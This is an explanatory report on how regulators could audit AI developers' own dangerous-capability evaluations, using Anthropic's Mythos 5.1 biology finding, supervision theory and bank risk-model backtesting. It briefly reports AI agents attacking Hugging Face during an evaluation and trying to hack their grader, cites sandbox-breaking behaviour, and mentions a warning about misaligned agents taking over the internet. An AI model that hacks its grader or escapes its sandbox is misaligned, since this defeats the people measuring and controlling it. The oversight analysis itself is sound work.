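# How Regulators Can Audit AI Developers' Own Tests for Dangerous Capabilities

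## What developers measure and what a regulator could examine

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. These are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out major cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Each such test or study is called an evaluation. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers with published policies for this work. Nine of those policies include conditions for halting a release.

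The developers wrote those policies, and they also do most of the testing. Banking has a similar arrangement, in which large banks estimate their possible losses with their own statistical models and government officials inspect the models. An AI regulator could similarly examine a developer's evaluation system, meaning everything the company uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, from the threat scenarios to the final sign-off.

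### One finding, from threat scenario to safeguards

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful example because its developer, Anthropic, published a good deal about how it tested the model. In its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Every step toward that conclusion involved a choice that could have changed it.

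Developers start with a threat scenario, which sets out who might do harm, with what resources, and where they would get stuck. Anthropic uses two for these weapons. In the first, people with something like an undergraduate science degree try to make a known weapon, and in the second, a well-resourced team tries to develop a novel one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the second team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and its weapon as one that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. In the older version of the policy that METR compared, the second scenario was about state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The tests should check whether a model can supply what the people in the scenario need, which is reliable instructions for an amateur and original research for a funded team of PhDs.

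A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards must apply. A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". By a small number Anthropic means, for example, hundreds, and it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. According to METR, OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives its baseline in a footnote, but the baseline matters as much as the model's performance, because the developer wants to know the difference between the two. A later baseline makes any new model seem to add less. Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update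 to CB-2.

The developer then picks its tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For Mythos 5.1, it asked experts to work through weapons scenarios with the model, a practice known as red teaming. It had teams of biologists use the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. It also ran automated tests on known viruses and two harder ones on biological design. In one of the design tests, the model had to produce new RNA sequences using a small unpublished dataset, a task that 57 skilled people had attempted before.

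Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. It matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test, whatever it knows. For the red teaming and the known-virus tests, Anthropic therefore relied largely on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a saved version of the model without the safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses the experts noticed were worse in the snapshot than in the finished model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Testers also choose how many attempts, how much time and how many tokens (word fragments) a model gets. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 got eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. It did better on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million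 tokens and supplied eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from.

The red-teaming experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, a different panel could produce quite a different result.

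The automated scores suggested the opposite of the final conclusion. Mythos 5.1 passed at least the lower of the thresholds Anthropic had set for notable capability on both design tests it had tied to CB-2. In the crop disease exercise, the graders could not reliably tell the work of generalist biologists from that of plant specialists, although the specialists did slightly better overall.

Anthropic settled the matter by expert judgement, treating the automated tests as necessary but insufficient evidence. It listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying: the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the scientific literature and gave badly calibrated technical advice. This argument is reasonable, since designing an RNA sequence falls far short of running a weapons programme. But an outsider cannot tell from it what result would have produced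 the opposite finding. In June, Anthropic had called the same finding for the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for the models before it, and in November it reached the finding again for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the November finding and asked what sort of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's sales. In ordinary cases, the board and a trust that shares in the company's governance learn of the decision afterwards.

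Finally, a regulator could examine the developer's safeguards, which do not always follow from its findings about capability. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted its help with sensitive biology more tightly than for weaker models. It offered the general public Fable 5.1, a version of the same underlying model with stricter blocks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about another 40% from the level of Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. The CB-2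 finding stayed the same throughout, so a regulator who watched only that finding would have missed these changes.

### Three ways to check the same model

A regulator who wanted to check Mythos 5.1 could set a fixed rule, test the model directly, or audit the evaluation system.

A fixed rule is a requirement whose content officials set in advance, such as a named test with a pass mark. For example, a rule might require the strictest safeguards for any model that beats the average expert on a test of virology questions with images. Experts average 0.221 on this test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Anthropic's other recent models scored about the same, so the rule would cover them all without distinguishing between them. Officials might instead have chosen a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene synthesis companies, and adopted Anthropic's own mark for "low concern", which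 is success on all ten target pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on only one, so the rule would not have required the strictest safeguards for it. Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it.

A software update alone can change which models exceed a fixed threshold. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology image test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic reasonably regards these differences as meaningless, but a legal limit of 0.57 would have flagged Opus 5 under the old version and Mythos 5 under the new one. Still, fixed rules are easy to enforce, and developers know in advance what is required. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their own policies.

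In a direct test, officials get access to the model and run their own evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did METR and a group called Frontier Design, Help Net Security reported. To check the September finding on biology, a regulator would want the helpful-only version, a larger panel of virologists and a larger budget. The result would not depend on the developer's word, and it could reveal weak elicitation in the developer's own tests.

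However, officials face the elicitation problem too, usually with less time and less practice on the model. Anthropic says that even experienced researchers find it hard and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of its models. So although a high score in an official test is strong evidence of danger, a low score is much weaker evidence of safety. Officials also would not learn from the test why the threshold is worded as it is, whether the developer ran evaluations that it never reported, or how capable the models are that it uses internally but has not released to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a model in isolation cannot verify all of a company's safety claims, because risk arises from the company's software, hardware and governance together.

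In an audit, someone other than those who did the work examines whether a system works as claimed. An auditor of the CB-2 finding would ask for every expert's ratings and instructions, the conversations behind the chemist's 0, and results from earlier snapshots. The auditor could also have the same experts repeat some tasks on the finished model to find out whether the snapshot they tested really was worse. Only the company's internal records can show whether the list of disqualifying weaknesses was written before the results came in, as a criterion, or afterwards, possibly as a rationalisation.

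Audits can also miss problems. The auditor relies on the developer's records and may never learn of a danger that nobody at the company thought to test for. Even flawless records can lead to a wrong finding if the tests measure the wrong thing. Rerunning a sample of tests makes the auditor less dependent on the records, but it helps much less with a badly chosen test, because the rerun has the same flaw.

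### Supervision, and what resembles it

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as a combination of information powers and discretion. Information powers let supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more information. Discretion lets them decide how to respond, from raising a concern informally to ordering the company to delay a launch. In the case of Mythos 5.1, a supervisor could have attended the meeting that settled the CB-2 question, talked to the dissenting chemist, and told the company to convene a second panel before release. With information powers alone, the supervisor could not have required the second panel. Wills concedes that discretion also carries risks, including arbitrary decisions and capture, in which supervisors come to share the outlook of the firms they oversee.

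Unlike supervision, a one-off audit ends with a report, which goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so an audit of the June finding would have been two models behind by the end of the year.

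An audit that the developer buys is a separate case, even if the auditor does identical work. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders who see non-public material today mostly do so under individual contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. They still favour private auditors, provided the auditors disclose their financial ties and are themselves overseen.

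Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the company picks its external reviewers with the trust's approval. The reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company, and they can publish criticism. But a full review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and important details have been redacted from the public version. A borderline judgment about biological weapons does not by itself require a review.

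Developers can also set up internal audit, a team of employees who check their colleagues' work for the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the validity of evaluations among the topics such a team could cover. A supervisor might well read the team's findings, and the private auditor's, before deciding what to examine.

### Why the question is open

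*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and suggested a supervisory authority or a licensing system. Three years later, oversight still relies mostly on the developers' own findings. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the definitions. OpenAI proposed a fuller regime to US policymakers in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the company had said far more about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing, and had left most of this for policymakers to build. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are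 adequate. These developers accept that someone else should check their work, and governments are now working out who that should be and what they may see.

Evidence on what such checks achieve comes from several sources, each with a different limitation. Theory can show who gains from an accurate measurement, but only under assumptions about what developers want. Statistical studies of banks can compare forecasts with the losses that followed. However, a bank's forecast can be checked every trading day, while events may test a finding that a model cannot help build a weapon only once, or never. Case histories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power show in detail how firms have misled their overseers, but people tend to write them after disasters, so successes go unrecorded. Experiments on AI testing can isolate a measurement error, but they don't involve a company under pressure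 to release a product. The outside reviews that frontier developers have already allowed are the closest to a regulator's audit. There are few of them so far, and the developers had a large say in the terms.

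## Theory: why audit the measurement, and whose incentives favour accuracy

A regulator who cannot define a safe model in advance can still require a company to look for danger competently, and then check its work. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory of this approach in 2003, calling it management-based regulation. They classified regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A government can tell firms what equipment or methods to use, or it can limit the result, such as tonnes of a pollutant, and let firms choose the method. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, and requires each firm to study its own hazards, decide how to control them and keep records for inspectors. For example, each US seafood processor identifies the points where its fish could become unsafe, sets limits for those points and logs the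 readings.

Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach best suited to industries where firms differ too much for one prescribed method and where government cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions apply to dangerous capabilities. Developers use different thresholds, baselines and tests. The public cares whether a model ever helps someone cause mass harm, and nobody can observe that before a release, but an inspector can observe how the company looked for the danger.

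The weakness is that a firm can write its plan to suit itself. If a fish processor logs false temperatures, its customers will get ill and some will complain, but a developer that understates a dangerous capability may never hear about the consequences.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this idea for frontier AI. The law would begin with broad principles, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor each developer's compliance, and governments would urgently hire people able to assess it. The requirements would become more specific as good practice became established. Some could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report, while others, such as how to prevent misuse, should stay abstract for now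 because the best techniques keep changing. By the same reasoning, a law could already require developers to report how many attempts and tokens they gave a model in each test, without specifying which tests to run.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that heavier use of rules might be better if the assumptions fail. One is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. This is plausible up to a point, since an official could notice that three chemists are too few to settle a question without knowing how to design a better test. But an official who only reads the company's argument will miss weak elicitation, because the argument can be sound even when the score is too low. Two other assumptions are that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the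 public's. These are in tension, because the people who know most about the tests have reasons to use that knowledge badly. A government that adopted the principles but postponed close oversight would therefore end up with the worst version of the scheme, in which developers have discretion and nobody closely checks how they use it.

### When supervision is worth its risks

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues that officials should have wide discretion as well as access. He says governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

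The claim that nothing else would work is strong when the alternative is fixed rules. Many proposed and existing laws, for instance, apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since made large gains by letting models reason for longer when they answer, and a threshold for training doesn't count the computing power this uses. Courts mostly act after the harm, which limits liability as an alternative. Wills also doubts that traditional liability can deal with risks on the scale of weapons development.

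Industry self-regulation under government control is a more serious alternative. An article in Lawfare proposes copying FINRA, the body through which US securities brokers govern themselves under binding rules that the government can approve or change. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members but has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. If Congress gave it all three, it would still need supervision by inspectors who read internal documents and use their judgement, but those inspectors would be privately employed. Wills's argument from necessity is therefore a strong one against relying on rules alone, but it does not show that the inspectors must be civil servants.

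Whether the aim outweighs the risks of discretion depends on how large the danger is, and Wills accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He answers that supervision lets a government watch and learn while it holds off on rigid rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is less tentative about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and he runs one of the companies in question. Still, even a small chance of such losses would justify paying some inspectors, though it would less easily justify letting them stop a product.

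Access to information makes the supervisor a target for hackers, while discretion to give orders invites arbitrary ones. A government unsure of the danger could therefore grant access first and demand stronger evidence before the supervisor used its power to give orders. Wills expects something like this sequence. Supervisors would at first spread good safety practices from one developer to another, and would delay deployments or revoke licences only if they later found serious risks.

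Access is much less useful to auditors who have no power to act. Amodei has promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to the company's systems much like an employee's, and he cites banking as a precedent. ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, disputed the comparison in an interview with CNBC. US bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in its management, whereas Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said the arrangement would look a lot like an internal compliance department if the company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

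Banking and nuclear power are the obvious places to look for evidence on whether supervision could succeed, because US officials watch individual firms continuously in both industries. In 2014 each of the eight largest bank holding companies had a dedicated Federal Reserve team of 15 to 20 staff, and nuclear inspectors keep offices at the plants. Firms in both industries can profit from gaming a predictable check. Their operations are too complicated to follow from a standard report, and conditions can deteriorate between scheduled inspections. Accidents are expensive enough to justify the cost of constant attention, and there are few enough firms or sites to make it affordable.

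Frontier AI has most of these features. A developer that knows the official test in advance can train for it, which is harder to do when the supervisor may ask for anything. The supervisor still depends on files that the company's staff selected and sorted, and there will be far more of them than twenty people can read. Frontier AI is also complex, which is a reason to keep the same officials on one developer long enough to learn its software and its people. But even they may not be able to understand it well enough, since the developers themselves only partly understand their models.

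Frequent releases strengthen the case for continuous attention. Anthropic released three versions of one model in about six months. The most dangerous period may also come before release, while a company is using the model for its own research, and officials who arrived only for the launch would miss it.

Between three and six US companies work at the frontier. Overseeing them at the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels would take 45 to 120 supervisors. That would be a small agency, but hiring would be hard because developers pay so well. Wills thinks real decision-making authority would attract some people. The number of companies could also grow as today's capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

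We should be cautious about drawing lessons from industries that already have such supervisors. Public fear after accidents may be as good an explanation for the inspectors at nuclear plants as any of these features. Banks and nuclear plants also have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the trading loss that a bank should exceed only on rare days, or the expected frequency of damage to a reactor core. AI models have no comparable measure, which is a reason to prefer judgement over fixed rules but also makes it hard to tell whether the judgement was good. The IMF's *The Discretion Dilemma* (2025), a review of a history of American bank supervision, warns that without better data, discretion could become guesswork. Frontier AI meets this condition less securely than Wills's other two.

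### The case against, and the replies

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) doubts that supervisors would have enough leverage over AI developers. He accepts that the comparison with banking has some merit, but banks have to tolerate supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its model for anyone to download. No national supervisor has authority over developers elsewhere who build capable systems from published methods.

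Wills would create the missing dependency by law. Parliament or Congress would, for example, prohibit developers from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. This works only on a company that wants to stay in the country. The largest developers have their staff, customers and data centres in the United States, so their threat to leave seems weaker than Koonin suggests. His point about publishing a model is stronger, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating large developers as companies, whatever models they are building. This is a better trigger than computing power because a supervisor would keep its authority when training methods changed.

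Koonin's own proposals are closer to Wills's than his criticism suggests. He would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents for a designated government body, and he sees merit in letting officials require mitigations before a problem becomes a public crisis. But he rejects the idea that any of this constrains AI development worldwide. That objection is fair, but a supervisor who catches a mistaken finding at one of the leading developers is still useful.

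A more familiar objection is that regulation now would be premature, since nobody knows which requirements will turn out to be right. This has more force against detailed rules than against supervision, which commits the government to very little in advance. Waiting is also risky. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei points out that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to act. An existing authority whose staff know the companies could respond sooner. But starting early also gives supervisors longer to do two things Wills concedes they might do: use their powers too vigorously and hold back useful products, or extend their remit.

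The rule-of-law objection is harder to answer. Companies should be able to find out what the law requires of them, and officials should treat like cases alike. Tarullo (2026) observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make American banks. Eliminating all risk would severely restrict lending, so supervisors have had to decide how much to allow. As a result, people can at least partly blame them for almost any bank failure. A duty to keep AI risks "acceptable" would also leave officials to decide how much risk to allow. Two officials could read the same evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace a world-leading weapons expert and issue opposite orders without either breaking the law.

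Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department and less so for a new entrant. Procedural safeguards can help. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, draws on the example of FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a member before the government had reviewed the decision, and FINRA then changed its rules. The article recommends that any compulsory AI self-regulator have government review, due process, regular reporting and an expiry date after five years. A supervisor could also examine the same question at every developer at the same time, which would at least expose unequal treatment. None of these measures determines how much risk is acceptable. That decision belongs to a legislature, and so far legislatures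 have avoided it even for banks.

A final worry is that auditing a process rewards paperwork. A developer could have complete logs, signed minutes and a useless test. Koonin warns that documentation requirements can become "compliance theater". Chris Hughes, who favours bank-style supervision for AI, admits in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an Arabic version of his column, that some administrations tried to strip bank supervisors of discretion and reduce their work to filling in checklists.

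An agency's good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI. The framework has no mandatory scoring formula and leaves much to examiners' judgement, and the agency said it did not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Yet National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advised firms to consider paying close attention to it when developing their compliance programmes. The advice is sensible, but firms that follow it can turn guidance for examiners into a compliance checklist.

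A partial remedy is for examiners to spend as little time as possible on paperwork. A Systemic Risk Centre publication (2025) describes bank examinations as disciplined and hard to cut corners on, but too rigid and labour-intensive when conditions change quickly. It proposes automating the monitoring of checklist items and documentation, and reserving full examinations for the higher risks. In an AI audit, software could confirm that every test has a log, leaving examiners free to rerun some of the tests and assess whether the developer chose the right ones.

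### What a bank and a developer stand to lose

The less a firm wants accurate results, the more a regulator needs to check its measurements. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes bank supervision as a principal–agent problem, in which a supervisor (the principal) tries to make a bank (the agent) act in society's interest. Banks have a stronger interest in accurate measurement than AI developers do, at least for some dangers.

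A bank uses its risk estimates to run its business. If it underestimates how many borrowers will default, it charges too little interest and lends too much, and its shareholders take the first losses. So its managers have a commercial reason to want accurate estimates.

Banks nevertheless have several incentives to underestimate their risk. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than their stake. Deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to demand better terms from a riskier bank. And when a supervisor lets a bank's own risk model set its capital, a lower estimate allows the bank to replace shareholders' money with cheaper borrowing. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted lending. A model that reduces the risk-weighted total from $100 billion to $80 billion frees $1.6 billion of capital. If capital costs five percentage points more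 than borrowing, the bank saves $80 million a year, and some banks have lowered their estimates to make such savings. But a bank that believes its own low estimate will make bad loans and discover its mistake when borrowers default.

A developer has much less commercial use for an accurate finding about biological weapons, because a customer who wants help with software gains nothing from it. If the developer finds that its model could assist a weapons team, it has to delay the release or add safeguards, and safeguards such as Anthropic's biology blocks can annoy paying customers by stopping legitimate work. If it wrongly finds that the model could not, the launch goes ahead on time, and most of the people who might suffer for the mistake have no connection to the company.

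Competition discourages caution, because customers can go to a rival during a delay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting an addressable market of $30 trillion. Amodei also writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Their agreement carries some weight because they disagree about a good deal else, including how far to trust Amodei. But neither measures how strong the pressure is or shows that it has changed a particular finding.

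Other incentives favour accuracy. Victims can sue, and a large developer has a lot to lose in court. However, victims would struggle to prove that the model made the difference when the attackers could also have used scientific papers or another company's model. Reputation matters too, particularly to business customers and to employees who can easily find another job. But understating a finding damages a company's reputation only if it comes out, so this incentive is weak unless somebody can discover the truth.

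Developers have a private reason to test carefully for loss of control that they mostly lack for biological weapons. A biological attack would probably hit other people, while agents that escape control start out on the developer's own computers, among its research, security systems and tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation and tried to hack the software that graded them. This damaged OpenAI's ability to measure its own models, which the company also needs to do for commercial reasons. The private incentive may still be too weak, because the same agents do valuable research and restricting them is expensive. If a supervisor has time to examine only one finding closely, these incentives suggest choosing the one on biology.

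Alarming results can even be good for business, which may give a developer a reason to exaggerate the danger. A frightening model sounds powerful, and fear may lead to rules that hurt rivals. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would burden newcomers and benefit established companies such as Anthropic. Hill makes a milder argument about banks, that the cost of constant supervision can favour large firms that can absorb it.

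A chief executive can say that AI is dangerous with little consequence for the company, while a finding that the company's own model has crossed a capability threshold triggers its safeguards. The same company could therefore profit from general warnings and still prefer to avoid the finding. Amodei also announced at the end of November, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, so the delay was presumably expensive, which suggests that the company will sometimes spend money on caution. Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay cost or what else the company gained, since the same post promoted legislation that would bind its competitors. An auditor should be ready to find errors that overstate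 a model's dangerous capabilities as well as errors that understate them.

### An illustration: how large a penalty would have to be

A small calculation shows how these incentives combine. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a developer's tests reveal a dangerous capability, and the company can either report it accurately or understate it. An accurate report costs the company C in delay and safeguards. If it understates the result, it bears its own share of the expected harm, h, and with probability p someone catches it and imposes a fine F. A company that cares only about money will report accurately if

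pF + h ≥ C, or equivalently F ≥ (C − h) / p.

Suppose a product would earn $200 million a month, so a month's delay would cost the company that much (C). Suppose also that understating the result adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the company would bear only 2% of that harm through lawsuits and lost business, h is $20 million. Spending $200 million to avoid $1 billion of expected harm is worthwhile for society, but it would save the company only $20 million.

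If p is 0.3, the fine must be at least ($200 million − $20 million) / 0.3, or $600 million. Other values of p and h give the following minimum fines, with C fixed at $200 million.

| Chance of being caught (p) | Own share of harm h = $0 | h = $20 million | h = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2,000 million | $1,800 million | $1,000 million |
| 0.3 | $667 million | $600 million | $333 million |
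| 0.6 | $333 million | $300 million | $167 million |

An audit works mainly by raising p, the chance of being caught. This is the chance that someone examines the finding multiplied by the chance that the examiner notices the problem. If officials examine half of all findings and notice 60% of the understatements in them, p is 0.3. If they examined every finding and still noticed 60%, p would rise to 0.6 and the necessary fine would halve to $300 million. Better examiners would also raise p, by noticing more understatements. A law that sets large fines but doesn't fund examiners has to rely on leaks to reveal understatements.

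The cost of delay matters just as much. For a product that earns $2 billion a month, C is $2 billion, and with p at 0.3 and h at $20 million the fine has to reach $6.6 billion. In an industry that grows this fast, a maximum fine set in law as a fixed sum would soon be too low. A rule that made every developer with the same capability adopt the same safeguards would instead lower the cost of caution for each company, because customers would have fewer places to go.

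Publicity also makes honest reporting less costly. If an alarming result brings in $50 million of new business, the net cost of reporting it falls to $150 million and the necessary fine falls to about $433 million. If it brought in more than $200 million, the company would gain by reporting a danger that did not exist.

So far the developer pays only a fine when someone catches it. Suppose that a supervisor can also order the safeguards before anyone comes to harm. A company that gets caught then pays C as well as F, and the harm occurs only if nobody catches it. The condition becomes

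p(C + F) + (1 − p)h ≥ C, or F ≥ (1 − p)(C − h) / p.

With the original numbers, the necessary fine falls by 30%, from $600 million to $420 million. At p = 0.6 it falls by the same $180 million, from $300 million to $120 million, or 60%. If the supervisor were certain to catch the company, no fine would be necessary, because understating would gain the company nothing. Within this simple model, this supports Wills's combination of information and discretion. The power to impose safeguards does little to deter a company if the supervisor rarely finds anything, but it deters more as detection becomes more likely.

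The model leaves out a lot by treating a developer as one person who cares only about money. In practice, a finding passes through testers, managers and a chief executive, who may want different things. Many people who test models for dangerous capabilities presumably care about safety, and some would refuse to sign a result they thought was false or would report it to someone outside. That makes understatement harder and more likely to be discovered. Such staff offer less protection against a chief executive who makes the final decision and can reach a different conclusion from the same honestly reported results.

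It also assumes that the company knows the truth. A developer may understate a capability because its elicitation was poor or its panel too small. If examiners cannot distinguish honest error from deceit, honest companies will pay fines too. A developer that never lies but misses one dangerous capability in ten would expect to pay 0.1 × 0.3 × $600 million, or $18 million, for each dangerous model. The threat of such fines would encourage some better testing, but it would also discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, because a company can't misreport a result it never obtained. Regulators could reduce this problem by heavily punishing hidden results and skipped tests, and by treating a documented judgement that later proves wrong as a reason to improve the test.

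## Statistical studies: what happened when banks measured their own risk

Since the 1990s, large banks have used their own risk models to set part of their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Researchers who compared the banks' estimates with what happened afterwards found that banks tended to report lower risk where a low figure saved them more. It is much harder to tell whether anyone meant to mislead.

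### How supervisors check a bank risk model

A trading model estimates how much a bank could lose on its investments over a short period. A credit model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators turns that probability into a risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts towards the bank's capital requirement. At the standard requirement of 8%, a bank must hold €5.20 of capital against a €100 loan with a risk weight of 65%.

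Supervisors first decide whether a bank may use its model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany from 2007, under the international agreement Basel II. Each bank submitted a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, and the bank had up to five years to move them to its own models. Supervisors examined the model for each portfolio, generally in the order banks applied. Once they approved a model, the bank had to move every loan in the portfolio to it permanently, so the bank could not select only the loans to which the model gave a low risk weight.

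The bank also had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years. The reasoning is that a bank won't want to lend on figures it knows to be wrong. But this requirement protects the supervisor only if the bank relies on the figure it reports, and evidence from interest rates suggests that some German banks did not.

After approval, the bank has to keep validating the model. German banks did this every year and had to adjust any model whose estimates did not match actual defaults or losses. For US banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says reviewers should examine the model's assumptions and data, compare its output with real outcomes and watch for deterioration as conditions change. The guidance calls this work "effective challenge" and says reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get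 the model changed.

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued this guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. SR 11-7 applied to all banks, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, but the new guidance is mainly for those with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) noted that the agencies planned to ask for information about such models.

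Supervisors do their own checks in addition to the bank's validation. They backtest trading models by comparing the forecasts with the results that followed. They also send inspectors to the bank and compare different banks' estimates for identical loans, real or hypothetical. Many countries also set a floor, a minimum requirement that applies however low the model's estimate is.

### The backtest, worked through

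Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at 99% confidence predicts that it will lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, sets out the backtest in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The test uses one-day forecasts because a loss over several weeks would come partly from trades made after the forecast. Even a single day's result includes new trades and fees, and steady fee income can hide a faulty model. Banks therefore calculate both the actual result for each day and the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions. Supervisors use whichever version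 gives more exceptions.

Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound 99% model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%. A supervisor who questioned every model with five or more would therefore wrongly flag a sound one in 10.8% of years.

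The same formula gives how often a poor model passes. For example, a model with 98% coverage has exceptions on 2% of days, twice the rate the bank predicted, so 0.02 replaces 0.01 and 0.98 replaces 0.99. The Committee sorts results into a green zone of zero to four exceptions, an amber zone (formerly called yellow) of five to nine, and a red zone of ten or more.

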